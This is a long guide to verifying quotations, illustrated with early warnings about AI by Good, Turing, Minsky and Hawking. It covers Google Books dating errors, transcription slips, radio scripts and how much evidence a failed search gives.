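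PauseAI's version also begins in the middle of one of Good's sentences and capitalizes the first word it quotes, which hides the cut. The missing clause gives his reason for thinking that such a machine could improve on itself. The page also leaves out his definition of "ultraintelligent". Neither omission changes what Good says about control, so they don't matter if a speaker is using the quotation as a warning. They matter more if the speaker wants to explain why Good expected an intelligence explosion. The page describes Good only as a codebreaker who worked with Turing and names none of his works, although it gives a title and year for the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

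### Using mistakes to trace copying

When slides have no references, the mistakes they share may show where their content came from. Suppose twelve presentations give the wrong year for Varga's testimony. Ten give 2019, one gives 2015 and one gives 2061. Ten people would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the simplest explanation is that one person made it and the other nine copied it, directly or through someone else. On that assumption, the twelve wrong dates are three original errors and nine copies.

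The calculation fails if something would lead many people to make the same mistake independently. For example, if Varga gave a famous lecture in 2019, several speakers could have confused it with the hearing without seeing one another's slides. The calculation also can't identify people who copied the correct year, because they introduced no error to trace. The nine copies are therefore evidence about the twelve presentations with errors, but may be a poor guide to everyone else who quoted her.

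The same caution applies to Good's "last invention" sentence. Several websites put a full stop after "make", but two people could easily do that independently because a clause ends there. An odd spelling or a strange omission in the middle of a sentence is much better evidence that two texts are related.

Even then, a checker needs the original to know which version is the mistake. For example, one of the two extracts from Good's 1959 IBM report includes the word "on", but the other extract and Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline don't. If Good wrote "on", the two texts without it probably share a source, but if he didn't, they may agree simply because both are right. Counting the versions can't settle this, but checking page 17 of the report should.

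### Chatbots that search for quotations

Some quote sites now offer a chatbot as well as a search box. Quotewise promises that each answer from its QuoteGPT "links back to real quotes with citations", but the same page includes the composite Minsky statement without a citation. If QuoteGPT draws on the site's own collection, a user who asks for Minsky's views on AI could receive the composite, follow the link to check it and find the same three joined passages, with nothing to show that the words came from Darrach.

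## How to trace a printed quotation

To trace a printed quotation, a checker works back through dated texts to the page where the words first appeared, or as close to it as the surviving records go. Linking one copy of a quotation to another doesn't verify it. The steps below draw on the practice of three researchers: Garson O'Toole (a pen name), a computer scientist who runs the website Quote Investigator; Fred Shapiro, a Yale law librarian who edits *The Yale Book of Quotations*; and Ralph Keyes, who wrote *The Quote Verifier*.

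### The procedure

1. Collect the variants. Note every wording in circulation and every name attached to it. When O'Toole (2022), in *Adage*, looked into the advice "Always verify your quotations", he started with four versions, some of which had "references" or "citations" instead.
2. Pick the rarest phrase that the variants share. An exact search for a whole sentence fails if one word has changed. A search exercise from the University of Maryland began with "The best search one can do today is the search for excellence", but President Lyndon Johnson's sentence opened with "The noblest search of today". Only the second half would have found it. The versions of Minsky's remark about meat share so little that it is better to search for "Minsky" and "meat" together.
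3. Find the earliest dated appearances. Set a latest year and keep lowering it until the matches stop. Write down the first several matches, because the very first often has the wrong date.
4. Search books, newspapers, journals and archived web pages. Shapiro regularly searched twelve databases, including ProQuest and Newspapers.com for newspapers, JSTOR for journals, and Google Books and HathiTrust for books. If the supposed speaker wrote many books, AtlanticOER's *Using Google Books to Track Down Quotes* recommends trying Google Books before a general search engine.
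5. Get a scan of the page, and of the cover or title page that dates it. If none is online, ask a library.
6. Read the passages around the line. Check who is speaking, whether the author agrees, and whether the words have the same sense. Keyes found "whole nine yards" in an 1855 account of shirt making, where it may simply have measured cloth.
7. Look for corrections and denials in later issues, letters pages, biographies and company archives.
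8. Assign a status, and give the earliest known appearance separately, since a verified quotation can still have an older source.
9. Record the archives, phrases and date limits searched, including those that produced nothing.

A library copy doesn't always show when a book was published. In *Request Help Verifying Quote*, O'Toole (2025) thanked a fellow researcher, Dave Wilton, for examining *Common Misquotations* through Princeton's library. The book had no year of publication. Wilton noted that the first date on its checkout card was 4 June 1937, but O'Toole found a Melbourne newspaper that discussed the book on 22 December 1934, so it must have existed by then and could be older.

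A correction can change both the date and the meaning of a quotation. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was "a world market for about five computers". Freakonomics reproduces an explanation that *The Yale Book of Quotations* took from an IBM source. In April 1953 Watson told stockholders that the company had shown plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 firms. It had expected five orders and received 18. If that is right, the popular version has the wrong year, applies a figure for one model to all computers, and makes a sales success sound like a failed forecast. IBM had an interest in clearing Watson's name, so a newspaper report of the meeting would be a useful check.

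### Wrong dates in Google Books

Google Books is free and enormous, but it often has the wrong date for a magazine or journal. It may date every issue to the year the periodical began. In *Google Books*, Petzold (2007) describes searching books supposedly too old to mention the "Turing machine", an abstract computer that Turing described in the 1930s, and getting 63 matches. One was from the journal *Fundamenta Mathematicae*, dated 1920, but the visible lines came from a bibliography with entries dated 1959.

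The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg described other causes of misdating in Language Log's *Google Books* (2009). Google's software had apparently picked up years printed inside the books. It dated an 1890 book to 1774 because an advertisement in it gave that as the year a firm was founded. Jon Orwant of Google replied that one supplier had used 1899 to mean "no date", which had put 250,000 books in the wrong year. That explains only some of the errors. Nunberg looked up ten misdated books in the catalogues of the libraries they came from and found the right date for all ten. A checker can look up a book's date this way in a few minutes.

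Some Google Books errors are visible only on the scanned page. O'Toole reported in January 2022 that Google had dated an 1893 volume of Thoreau to 1803, apparently because the nine was misread as a zero. Wilton (2022), in *Google Books dating error category*, warned that libraries often bind several books together and that Google takes the title and date from the first. Shapiro (2022), in the same exchange, added that Google's page numbers may differ from the printed ones. O'Toole suspected that the software sometimes misses the end of an issue and keeps counting, so that the eighth page after a 200-page issue becomes page 208.

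In a 2010 mailing-list discussion, *Google's metadata mish-mash*, Nunberg said 5.8% of the books in one research collection had dates that were wrong by more than five years, even after its compilers had removed periodicals. The error rate can be far higher among the earliest matches for a phrase. Nunberg searched for "candy bar" in books dated before 1920 and found that 46 of the 66 matches had the wrong date.

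A search for the first use of a phrase is likely to turn up misdated books before genuine early ones, because a new phrase has few early uses and many later ones, some of which are listed under the wrong decade. Suppose 20 books from before 1950 contain a phrase, and 10,000 later books do too. If Google wrongly dates only 1% of the later books to before 1950, a search limited to that period returns 100 false matches and 20 true ones.

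### Snippets, scanning errors and later editions

When Google does not have the right to display a book, it may show only a snippet, which Wikipedia's page on Google Books and metadata errors describes as a small fragment of the page. A snippet can leave out the opening quotation mark, the speaker's name or the sentence in which the author rejects the quoted idea. Searching the same volume for the words at the edge of the snippet sometimes brings up the next few lines.

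A wrong date can also be why only a snippet appears. The American Historical Association's *Google Books* describes a volume of *History Teacher's Magazine* that seems to be from 1917 but is dated 1953. Readers often can't open such a volume because the false date makes it seem still in copyright.

Search engines rely on text that software has read from scanned pages, and the software sometimes misreads them. Petzold's matches included an Edith Wharton novel in which "lecturing-machine" broke across two lines after "lec", leaving "turing-machine" on the second line. In the 2010 discussion, some matches for "biomedical" were actually "biometrical".

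Errors in an online text can also hide a genuine source. In one online text of Darrach's article in *Life*, the sentence "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control" has "Pm" instead of "I'm". An exact search for the whole sentence would miss it, but a search for "spiral could get out of control" would find it. The same text splits "general" and "machine" at line ends in Minsky's forecast, and the heading about pets is missing its large decorative first letter. Short phrases from the middle of a sentence work best, and it helps to try more than one.

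A reprint can also contain material much newer than the original. Nunberg found a 1919 edition of *Robinson Crusoe* listed under 1719, the year its title page gives for the edition it reprinted. The book mentioned Charles Dickens in an advertisement. A checker can just as easily date a line too late by finding it in a 1990 paperback and not looking for the first edition. A preface, footnote or revised chapter may appear in only one edition, so the checker needs to see the line in the edition the citation names.

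### Reference works that repeat one another

Editors of printed quotation dictionaries can take a line and its source from an older dictionary. Shapiro writes in *You can quote them* that some reference works use traditional research methods "or no research methods at all", while others search the full text of old books and periodicals. If dictionaries have copied one another, their agreement is no better evidence than agreement among quote sites. A quick test is to compare their references. Three entries that cite separate original documents are more reassuring than three that give the same vague "remark".

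The Oxford dictionary long listed "Justice delayed is justice denied" as a saying of the late twentieth century. In the introduction to *The New Yale Book of Quotations* (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The New Yale Book of Quotations Is Published (Post 2 of 3)*), Shapiro cites earlier uses in an 1868 speech by William Gladstone and an 1838 Mississippi newspaper. An 1815 book contains almost the same words.

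A checker who ignores reference works can waste time too. In 2007 O'Toole traced the supposed Chinese curse "May you live in interesting times" to a 1944 book, six years earlier than the date on Wikipedia. Shapiro then pointed out that his dictionary already had a citation from 1939, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's third post on the dictionary. O'Toole bought a copy and three years later started Quote Investigator.

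### What the three researchers accept as evidence

O'Toole wants a dated text and shows readers how he checked it. According to Quote Investigator's *About* page, "verified with hardcopy" at the end of a citation means he obtained the book or periodical itself, while a database's name means he checked the citation there. He treats his answers as approximations that later finds may improve. He had more than four thousand unfinished investigations on file, so a quotation's absence from his website is not evidence that it is genuine or fake.

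Shapiro tries to credit an author when the evidence allows it and otherwise gives the oldest text he can find. He writes "Quoted in" before the oldest known publication of a line, or "Attributed in" if there is substantial reason to doubt that publication's attribution. He uses "Attributed in" for Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of computer memory ought to be enough for anybody, which he traces to an April 1993 magazine. The same label would suit Minsky's disputed forecast in *Life*.

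Keyes (2009) gives more weight to what people tell him. In *Why I Write*, he recalls finding "Winning isn't everything, it's the only thing" in the dialogue transcript of a 1953 film. The screenwriter told him the line came from the football coach Red Sanders. Keyes also found a microfilmed 1964 news report in which the protester Jack Weinberg said "Don't trust anyone over 30", and Weinberg confirmed that the line was his.

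The transcript is good evidence that the words existed by 1953, but the link to Sanders depends on a memory from decades earlier. Weinberg's confirmation also came late, and people may enjoy taking credit for a famous line, but his confirmation is more convincing because the news report had already named him.

Keyes also sometimes uses a biographer's judgement. J. P. Morgan supposedly said that anyone who had to ask the price of a yacht couldn't afford one. *Quote Verifier* (Keyes, 2006) finds no dependable evidence for this and cites Morgan's biographer Jean Strouse, who thought him too inarticulate for such a witty remark. Her judgement is a reason to doubt the quotation but doesn't disprove it, because inarticulate people occasionally say something clever. Likewise, a warning attributed to Turing could be authentic even if it doesn't sound like him.

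### The IBM motto

The line "Machines should work. People should think." shows that a quotation may be older than the source cited for it. Today in Science History's *IBM Quotes* lists it as an advertising slogan and cites page 298 of Frederic Withington's 1969 book *The Real Computer*. In *Motto Origin*, posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list on 1 September 2025, O'Toole (2025) reported that his earliest match was from 1968 and indicated that the phrase was an IBM motto.

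Peter Morris replied the next day under the same title (Morris, 2025). He linked to minutes that quoted the line, from a meeting on 13 February 1968. He had also found a snippet of the IBM advertisement itself, and he linked to five periodicals, including *Business Week*, *Forbes* and *Newsweek*. He wrote that these "all appear to be from 1967", with the "usual caveats".

He didn't say what the caveats were, but members of that mailing list had been discussing Google's date errors for years. The best-known error, dating an issue by the year its periodical began, is unlikely here because *Newsweek*, *Forbes* and *Business Week* all began decades before 1967. A more likely error is dating a bound volume by its first year. If a volume ran from 1967 into 1968, an advertisement from January 1968 could appear under 1967. Finding the same year in five periodicals doesn't rule this out, since IBM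 may have placed the advertisement in all of them in the same weeks.

The minutes are safer evidence because they include the date of the meeting. Based on what Morris and O'Toole reported, a writer can say that the motto was in use by February 1968 and possibly in 1967. One dated page from any of the five periodicals would confirm the earlier year.

The advertisement matters more for attribution than the exact month because it is IBM's own statement, while Withington's book reports IBM's words secondhand. The advertisement doesn't identify the copywriter, so crediting the line to a particular IBM executive would need separate evidence.

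### A slip in a careful transcription

Finding the right page doesn't prevent copying errors. Muehlhauser tracked down the originals of many early AI forecasts to read them in context, but his 2016 transcription of Minsky's forecast contains a mistake. In the scan of *Life*, the machine "will begin to educate itself" with fantastic speed, but Muehlhauser wrote "will be able to educate itself".

The previous sentence in *Life* says that the machine "will be able to read Shakespeare", so he may have accidentally repeated the phrase as he typed. He may also have taken the passage from someone else's copy. A scanning error is unlikely, because scanning software usually garbles letters and would not replace one sensible phrase with another.

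Changing "will begin" to "will be able to" would make the forecast a little weaker if a writer quoted that sentence alone, because the new wording predicts only an ability. The change is not material in Muehlhauser's case, because he also includes the next sentence, in which the machine reaches genius level within months, and his readers come to the same conclusion as readers of *Life*. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether Minsky said either one.

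Muehlhauser also gives the title as "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", but the headline in the scan has no "Meet". The extra word could come from the opening scene, where a scientist says "Meet Shaky". But *Life* may have used a longer title on its contents page, so the difference is not necessarily a mistake.

Both versions of the sentence about education sound natural, so someone reading only for sense can easily miss the change. Putting the two texts side by side and ticking off each word is safer, as is having one person read aloud while another follows the scan. A file-comparison program also works if the checker first rejoins words split at line ends, then looks at the page image wherever the texts differ.

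### What a failed search shows

When a search finds nothing, the line may be false or the search may have missed its source. How far the result should change a checker's mind depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the line is genuine, and let *c* be the chance that the search would find the source of a genuine line. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the line is genuine is

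p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the line is genuine and the search missed it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the line is false.

Suppose a checker investigates 1,000 lines, of which half are genuine. A thorough search with *c* = 0.9 finds sources for 450 of the genuine lines. The 550 lines left without a source are the 500 false ones and 50 genuine ones, so about 9% of them are genuine. A weak search with *c* = 0.3 misses 350 genuine lines, so 350 of the 850 lines without a source are genuine, or about 41%. "No source found" would therefore be strong evidence against a line after the thorough search, but fairly weak evidence after the weak one.

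These numbers are illustrative. The starting chance is often lower than a half, for example when a line appears only on quote sites under a very famous name. With *p* = 0.2, even the weak search lowers the chance to about 15%.

The formula also assumes that a search never finds a source for a false line. But a newspaper may have printed a false attribution, or a misdated magazine may look like an early record. If this happened with 100 of the 500 false lines, the thorough search would leave 450 lines without a source, and 50 of them, about 11% instead of 9%, would be genuine. More seriously, 100 of the 550 lines with apparent sources, about 18%, would be false. Examining the page and its date is the main protection against this.

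Nobody can measure *c* exactly, but a checker can judge whether it is high or low. In Dermot Turing's search, *c* was high for his uncle's public remarks and low for remarks his uncle made at dinner. For words spoken on air or in a lecture, even an excellent search of printed sources may miss a surviving recording or script.

More searching raises *c* only if it covers new material, so ten websites that search the same scans would barely improve on one. If two archives each had a 30% chance of containing the source, independently of each other, searching both would give a 51% chance of finding it. With *p* = 0.5, finding nothing in either would leave a 33% chance that the line was genuine. An entry such as "no match in Google Books, ProQuest or JSTOR, October 2026, three phrases tried" lets the next checker judge how thorough the search was and choose a different archive.

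## How to check broadcasts, lectures and interviews

Some of the most quoted early warnings about AI were spoken, and the surviving record may be a script typed beforehand or a transcript typed afterwards. Alan Turing's remarks about machines overtaking people come from two talks of about 1951, which later writers often confuse. No recording of either talk is available.

### Turing's two talks

On 15 May 1951, the BBC first broadcast "Can Digital Computers Think?" on the Third Programme, an evening radio service for serious talks, music and literature. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, describes it as the third of five talks by British computer pioneers. He also lists a repeat on 3 July, so a reference with that date isn't necessarily wrong.

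Turing argued that a computer with the right program could behave like a brain. Near the end he considered what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He thought this danger would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, if it came at all, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

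The line about machines taking control is from the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing asks his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are possible, then considers the consequences. The machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he writes, in the way described in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reprints both passages with page references, so they are easy to compare.

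In the first talk, people may keep control but still feel humiliated, while in the second they lose control. Only the first talk includes a rough timetable.

Turing took part in a third discussion with a similar title, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). Jones and the archive at King's College, Cambridge, date its first broadcast to 14 January 1952, but Gonçalves gives 15 January. Confusing it with the May 1951 talk could shift a forecast by half a century. In that talk, Turing thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably give typed answers that were very hard to tell from a man's. According to Gonçalves, in the 1952 discussion he expected a machine to pass one of his tests around the 2050s. The two tests may not have been equally hard, so the later date doesn't prove he had lost confidence.

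### A lecture or a radio programme?

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a radio discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio. Each week a guest gave a talk and a panel then discussed it, as the philosopher Jack Copeland explains in his introduction to the published text. The King's College catalogue entry describes Turing's talk as a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester, which a reader could mistake for a club.

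A cataloguer who had only the typescript and the programme's name could easily have mistaken the programme for a society. Copeland himself may once have classed the heretical theory talk as a lecture. His earlier edition was titled *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing* (Copeland, 1995). Jones's references show that it included the May 1951 talk and the January 1952 discussion, which are presumably the two broadcasts. The heretical theory talk would then be the lecture.

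Copeland's later description is more convincing because it includes the studio, the format and the names of regular panellists. A dated programme listing would be better still. The programme was named after the year it began but ran for several years, so "about 1951" is safer than "1951" until someone finds the date.

### What a script can prove

The BBC recorded all five Third Programme talks on discs before transmission, but Jones reports that no recording of them survives. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website by the biographer Andrew Hodges, says there is no known recording of Turing's "hesitant voice" at all.

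A checker may find what seems to be a recording of Alan Turing's radio broadcast but is actually someone else reading the script. In The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts*, a modern enthusiast explains that he read the script aloud because an exhibition in Cambridge had no recording of Turing to play. Someone could easily copy the audio without this explanation. The emphasis and pauses are the enthusiast's, so the audio is not evidence of how Turing sounded.

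Two kinds of written record survive for the May talk. King's College has Turing's script, which the catalogue entry for *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951) describes as an eight-sheet typescript with handwritten annotations. The BBC has a transcript that its clerical staff typed from the recording soon afterwards. Jones says the staff were not specialists and sometimes misheard.

The script and the transcript are most useful together. If both have the same sentence, Turing almost certainly said it. If they differ only in words that sound alike, the typist probably made a mistake. If the transcript has an extra sentence, Turing probably added it at the microphone. A sentence that appears only in the script is harder to explain, because Turing may have skipped it, the producer may have cut it, or the typist may have missed it.

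Jones prints about ten passages of Turing's talk from the BBC transcript, and they match a retyped online copy of *Can Digital Computers Think?* almost word for word. If the online copy comes from Turing's script, as seems likely, he kept closely to the script. But the copy gives no source, and Jones corrected the transcriber's mishearings without marking them, so the talk may have differed from the script more than a reader can see.

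Jones doesn't quote the passage about turning off the power, but found a review that gives some evidence that Turing broadcast at least the passage's opening. The review appeared in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly, in an issue dated nine days after the talk. The reviewer, Martin Armstrong, said that many people dislike the idea of thinking machines and ask "where would we be?" if machines could think. In the script, Turing asks "where should we be?" if a machine thinks "more intelligently than we do". Armstrong changed the wording and left out superior intelligence, but he had clearly heard something close to the scripted question.

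The script also suggests that Turing was attributing the question to other people. He first says that many people oppose thinking machines "simply because they do not like the idea", then puts the question first among the features that make the idea unpleasant. Quoting only the question can therefore make an objection he was describing look like his own warning. His later statement that the danger "can give us anxiety" is better evidence of his own view, and it shows that he shared some of the worry.

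*Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* is less well documented. King's College has two versions in one file and another typescript in a second, but the BBC transcripts that Jones used cover only the Third Programme series. The typescripts are good evidence of what Turing wrote, but they can't show whether he said "take control" on the air or qualified the remark when the panel questioned him. The safest wording is that the line comes from his typescript for a talk of about 1951.

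Retyping a script can introduce new errors too. In the online copy of the May talk, Turing refers to the view "which I told myself", where Jones has "hold". In the same copy, people will "provably" go on using computers mainly for planned calculations for many years, where Turing almost certainly wrote "probably". The one-letter change turns a cautious forecast into a claim of proof, and a spellchecker wouldn't flag it. Readers can check such words against the page images at King's College, which also show any handwritten changes.

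### Lovelace on the radio

Listeners can't hear quotation marks, so it can be unclear whether a speaker is quoting or summarising. One example from the same BBC series is Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century.

In the first talk, the mathematician Douglas Hartree said that Lovelace's words still applied, and quoted them as "the machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform". Three days later Max Newman repeated this version, "as quoted by Professor Hartree", and said that it should be treated with some reserve. Turing spoke a week after Newman. In his script, Lovelace says that the machine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". He pointed out that the rest of her passage makes it tempting to insert "only".

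The extra word "only" matters in an argument about control because it rules out results that the machine's programmers did not foresee. Without it, "whatever we know how to order" describes what the machine can do. Turing agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but said that they may not know the consequences of their orders.

Hartree referred to Lovelace's "words", which suggests he meant to quote her. The transcriber or Jones added the quotation marks later. Turing also says Hartree had quoted the longer passage, so Hartree may have given her exact wording elsewhere in his talk. A checker with just Newman's talk would have no reason to suspect the word "only", because Newman named both the original author and the person he was quoting.

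### Four versions of "take control"

The most famous sentence in Turing's lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* now circulates in several forms. It appears on PauseAI's page of quotations and in an article by APC, a network that works on internet rights. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a magazine article about Stuart Russell's Reith Lectures, also quotes it. Another version introduces Russell's *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, an opinion piece on the science news site ScienceNordic.

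| Text | Wording | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's typescript | "we should have to expect the machines to take control" | Follows an assumption made "for the sake of argument"; ends with a reference to *Erewhon* |
| PauseAI | The same | Omits the assumption and *Erewhon* |
| Prospect | The same | Omits the assumption and puts a sentence from the other talk before the line |
| APC | "we should expect the machines to take control" | Says that Turing "predicted" it |
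| ScienceNordic | "We should expect that machines will take control" | Says that Turing "concluded" it |

The most harmful change is the missing "have to" in the last two versions. When Turing wrote "we should have to expect", he meant "we *would* have to expect", because he was describing what would follow from his assumption. "We should expect" sounds like advice or a plain forecast. Dropping "have to" removes the last sign that the sentence is conditional, and APC's "predicted" reinforces the misreading.

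Turing did think the condition might well be met. In the May talk, he said he was inclined to believe people would find a program that made a computer behave like a brain. But a remark from a different talk doesn't make the altered quotation accurate. A writer could quote the conditional sentence and then cite the May talk for Turing's view of the condition.

ScienceNordic's version also adds "that" and "will" and drops a "the". Someone may have translated the sentence from English and back, since the site covers Nordic research. An editor could equally have written it from memory. Nothing suggests that Russell chose the words, since websites often add their own introductions to opinion pieces.

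Russell goes further than Turing in the abstract of a 2025 talk, on the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025) page, where he says that Turing "predicted the eventual loss of human control" but was wrong to think doom inevitable. This is loose even for reported speech, because neither passage says that doom is inevitable. In the May talk, Turing considered the possibility that people would keep the machines subservient.

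### What is lost with *Erewhon*

PauseAI kept Turing's conditional wording and his "it seems probable", which Prospect left out. The first cut in its quotation removes Turing's statement that the machines would not die. An ellipsis shows readers that something is missing, but PauseAI capitalises the next word, "They", so half a sentence looks like a whole one. The missing clause was part of Turing's reason for expecting machines to win.

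PauseAI makes the second cut without marking it, putting a full stop after "control" where Turing continued "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon.'" Prospect mentions the novel in its next paragraph and explains that the people in it have banned machines for fear of creating their own successors.

Omitting the novel doesn't change how likely Turing thought the outcome was, but it may change how readers think he felt about it. Gonçalves reads the two talks as satire, aimed partly at intellectuals who feared losing their status. He argues that Turing hoped intelligent machines would help spread power more widely in society, and that Butler was one of Turing's models. The script gives this reading some support, because just before the line about control, Turing jokes that intellectuals would be wrong to fear for their jobs, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand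 the machines.

But people also joke about things that worry them, and Turing's remark about anxiety in the May talk may have been sincere. A recording might have helped, because listeners can sometimes hear irony that readers miss. Without one, a writer who calls the line a warning should keep the reference to *Erewhon* or mention it nearby, so that readers can judge the tone. PauseAI's page could do this by adding one clause, and it already includes a passage by Butler on the same theme.

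### Removing the word "remote"

Wilks (2019) quotes the May talk as a "warning" in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the printed text of a 2019 lecture at Gresham College in London. He correctly copies Turing's sentences about intelligence and switching off the power, then ends the quotation with "This new danger is certainly something which can give us anxiety."

Wilks made that sentence by joining parts of two of Turing's sentences without an ellipsis. The first three words come from "But this new danger is much closer", and the rest comes from the end of a sentence two sentences later. The cut removes a comparison with the chance that pigs or rats might one day overtake people, which Turing thought would take several million years. It also removes "much closer", the reference to the next thousand years, and the word "remote".

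Wilks's version fails the restoration test if a writer uses it to show how soon Turing expected trouble. A reader learns that the danger is new and worrying, and may well assume that it is near. Turing thought it was near only compared with the danger from pigs and rats. Restoring "much closer" alone would mislead the reader more, because they wouldn't know what the danger was closer than.

Wilks had no obvious reason to make Turing sound more alarmed. Wilks's own lecture argues that fears of superintelligence are overblown, so keeping the word "remote" would have helped his case. He may have shortened the passage to fit, or copied a version that someone else had shortened.

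### Tracing a mistake to the speaker or the reporter

Prospect's article combines the two talks in a different way. It introduces Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", and then gives three quotations from Turing, none of which comes from that paper. The words "he said at the time" introduce the first quotation. The first and third come from the heretical theory talk, and the second, about a machine that thinks more intelligently than people, comes from the May talk.

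The article names only the 1950 paper, so most readers will look for the quotations there and fail to find them, even if "at the time" just means "around then" and a year's difference is small. The order of the quotations also creates a new argument, because a question from a talk in which people might keep control now leads to the conclusion that machines would take it.

The writer attended Russell's first lecture, so the mistake could have started with Russell. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021) page, anyone can listen to the lecture or read a transcript. A checker can search the transcript for "feeble", an unusual word that should lead to the passage. If Russell gave the date as 1951, the mistake is Prospect's. If he gave no date, the writer probably supplied the connection with the 1950 paper. If he said 1950, Prospect repeated his error. If the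 passage isn't there, the writer either found the quotations elsewhere or heard something that the BBC cut before broadcast.

In his 2025 abstract, Russell dates Turing's prediction to 1951, so he evidently knew the right year by then. That makes Prospect the more likely source of the confusion, but Russell could still have misspoken in front of an audience, and the transcript is much better evidence of what he said.

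### Checking a recording

The steps below work for recorded lectures, interviews and hearings.

1. Find the longest version. Start with the organisation that held or broadcast the event, and compare the length of the file with the length of the event. A two-minute clip is an excerpt even if its title says "interview".
2. Check when the speaker said the words, since the date of an upload or a broadcast can be later. The BBC recorded Turing's May talk before its first transmission, for example.
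3. Write down the start and end times of the quotation, along with the title and total length of the recording. The same sentence will appear at a different time in a shorter edit.
4. Begin listening before the question, and continue until the subject changes.
5. Write out the words by ear before looking at captions or a transcript. Someone who has already read a wrong word is likely to hear it.
6. Note laughter, sarcasm, a change of voice, or any sign that the speaker is repeating another person's view.

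A question may contain a condition that the answer leaves out. Suppose a committee member asks Ilona Varga, "What will happen if nobody fits an override?" and she replies, "These systems will probably shut down the grid." A clip of her reply contains every word she spoke, but it is as misleading as the headline that removed her "if" clause. An ellipsis would not help, because nothing was cut from her reply. The writer has to include or describe the question.

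A quotation attributed to a guest may also contain the interviewer's words. If an interviewer asks whether AI is "an existential threat" and the guest answers "Yes, I think so", a reporter can write that the guest agreed, but shouldn't quote the guest as saying "an existential threat", because the interviewer said it.

### Hawking and the word "full"

Stephen Hawking told the BBC in a December 2014 interview that the development of "full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race". The statement was his own and did not come from the article he had signed with three other scientists that spring. Prospect's quotation includes the word "full" and is dated to 2014, but Prospect does not mention the BBC.

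"Full" is easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without it, but it limits the kind of system Hawking was talking about. Software that recognises faces or translates menus is artificial intelligence, though few people would call it full artificial intelligence. Without the word, he seems to say that developing any AI could end humanity, and a critic can make him look foolish by pointing to a harmless program. Under the restoration test, the cut is material because it changes what the claim covers.

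Hawking's word "full" could describe a machine that matches people at everything or one that goes well beyond them, and the sentence alone doesn't show which he meant. A checker should listen to the surrounding answers for anything that clarifies his meaning, and should not replace "full" with a more modern term such as "superintelligent".

Hawking composed his sentences on a computer, which spoke them in a synthetic voice, so a listener can't learn much from emphasis or hesitation. But he was also less likely than most speakers to say "full" by accident.

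Hawking's "could" needs the same care as Minsky's "may", because replacing either word with "will" turns a possibility into a forecast. A headline that says AI "could end mankind" keeps Hawking's uncertainty but drops the word "full", so it misstates the kind of AI he was talking about.

Very short quotations cause a different problem, because they can leave out the words that show how confident the speaker was. In the sentence about Hawking, Prospect also says that Elon Musk has warned that AI could be "our biggest existential threat". "Could be" is outside the quotation marks and is the magazine's paraphrase, so a reader can't tell whether Musk said "is", "could be" or "might be", or was guessing in answer to a question. Anyone who extends the quotation to include "could be" without checking the recording is guessing how confident he was.

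### Translated speech

Prospect also quotes Vladimir Putin as saying in 2017 that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Putin was speaking Russian, so the English wording is a translator's. Two fair translations can differ, so a search for one exact version may miss the others.

The magazine's square brackets around "AI" mean that an editor replaced or added something, perhaps because the translation had a vaguer phrase that referred to an earlier sentence. The checker needs the Russian to see what the phrase was and whether it referred to all of AI or only part of it. If it plainly referred to AI, the brackets are accurate and helpful, as they were for "the people in the Pentagon" in Minsky's complaint.

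Someone who knows Russian well should translate the sentence from a Russian recording or transcript without looking at the English reports, then compare the translation with those reports. They should take particular care with the Russian noun translated as "ruler", because "ruler", "master" and "leader" suggest different kinds of power. They should also check whether the verb expresses a firm prediction.

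Even a perfect translation of one sentence may not show why Putin said it. He could have been announcing an ambition for Russia, or warning about what would happen if another country achieved it first. Prospect uses the remark in a passage about autonomous weapons and repressive governments, which encourages the more threatening reading. The checker should translate the surrounding Russian sentences to test that reading before deciding whether the short English version is fair. Until then, a writer can quote the English with the words "in translation" and name the publication that printed it.

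## Well-known lines with no located source

Some quotations can't be traced to a document that anyone can examine. The best-known example in the AI debate is the warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Writers usually credit it to IBM in 1979. A photograph of the page is online, but the original no longer exists.

### The IBM page and its owner

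The earliest known appearance of the image is a Twitter post by @bumblebike. The software developer Simon Willison dates the tweet to February 2017 in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), and the blog post *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) gives the day as the 17th. Neither source rules out an earlier post.

Willison asked on Twitter in June 2024 whether anyone knew more about the source. Jonty Wareing replied that somebody had found the page among their father's work documents, and that a flood had later destroyed it. Wareing had also written to IBM's corporate archives. Max Campbell, at the reference desk, answered that he had searched the collection several times for "this presentation" without finding it, and had very little information to go on. According to Wareing, branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

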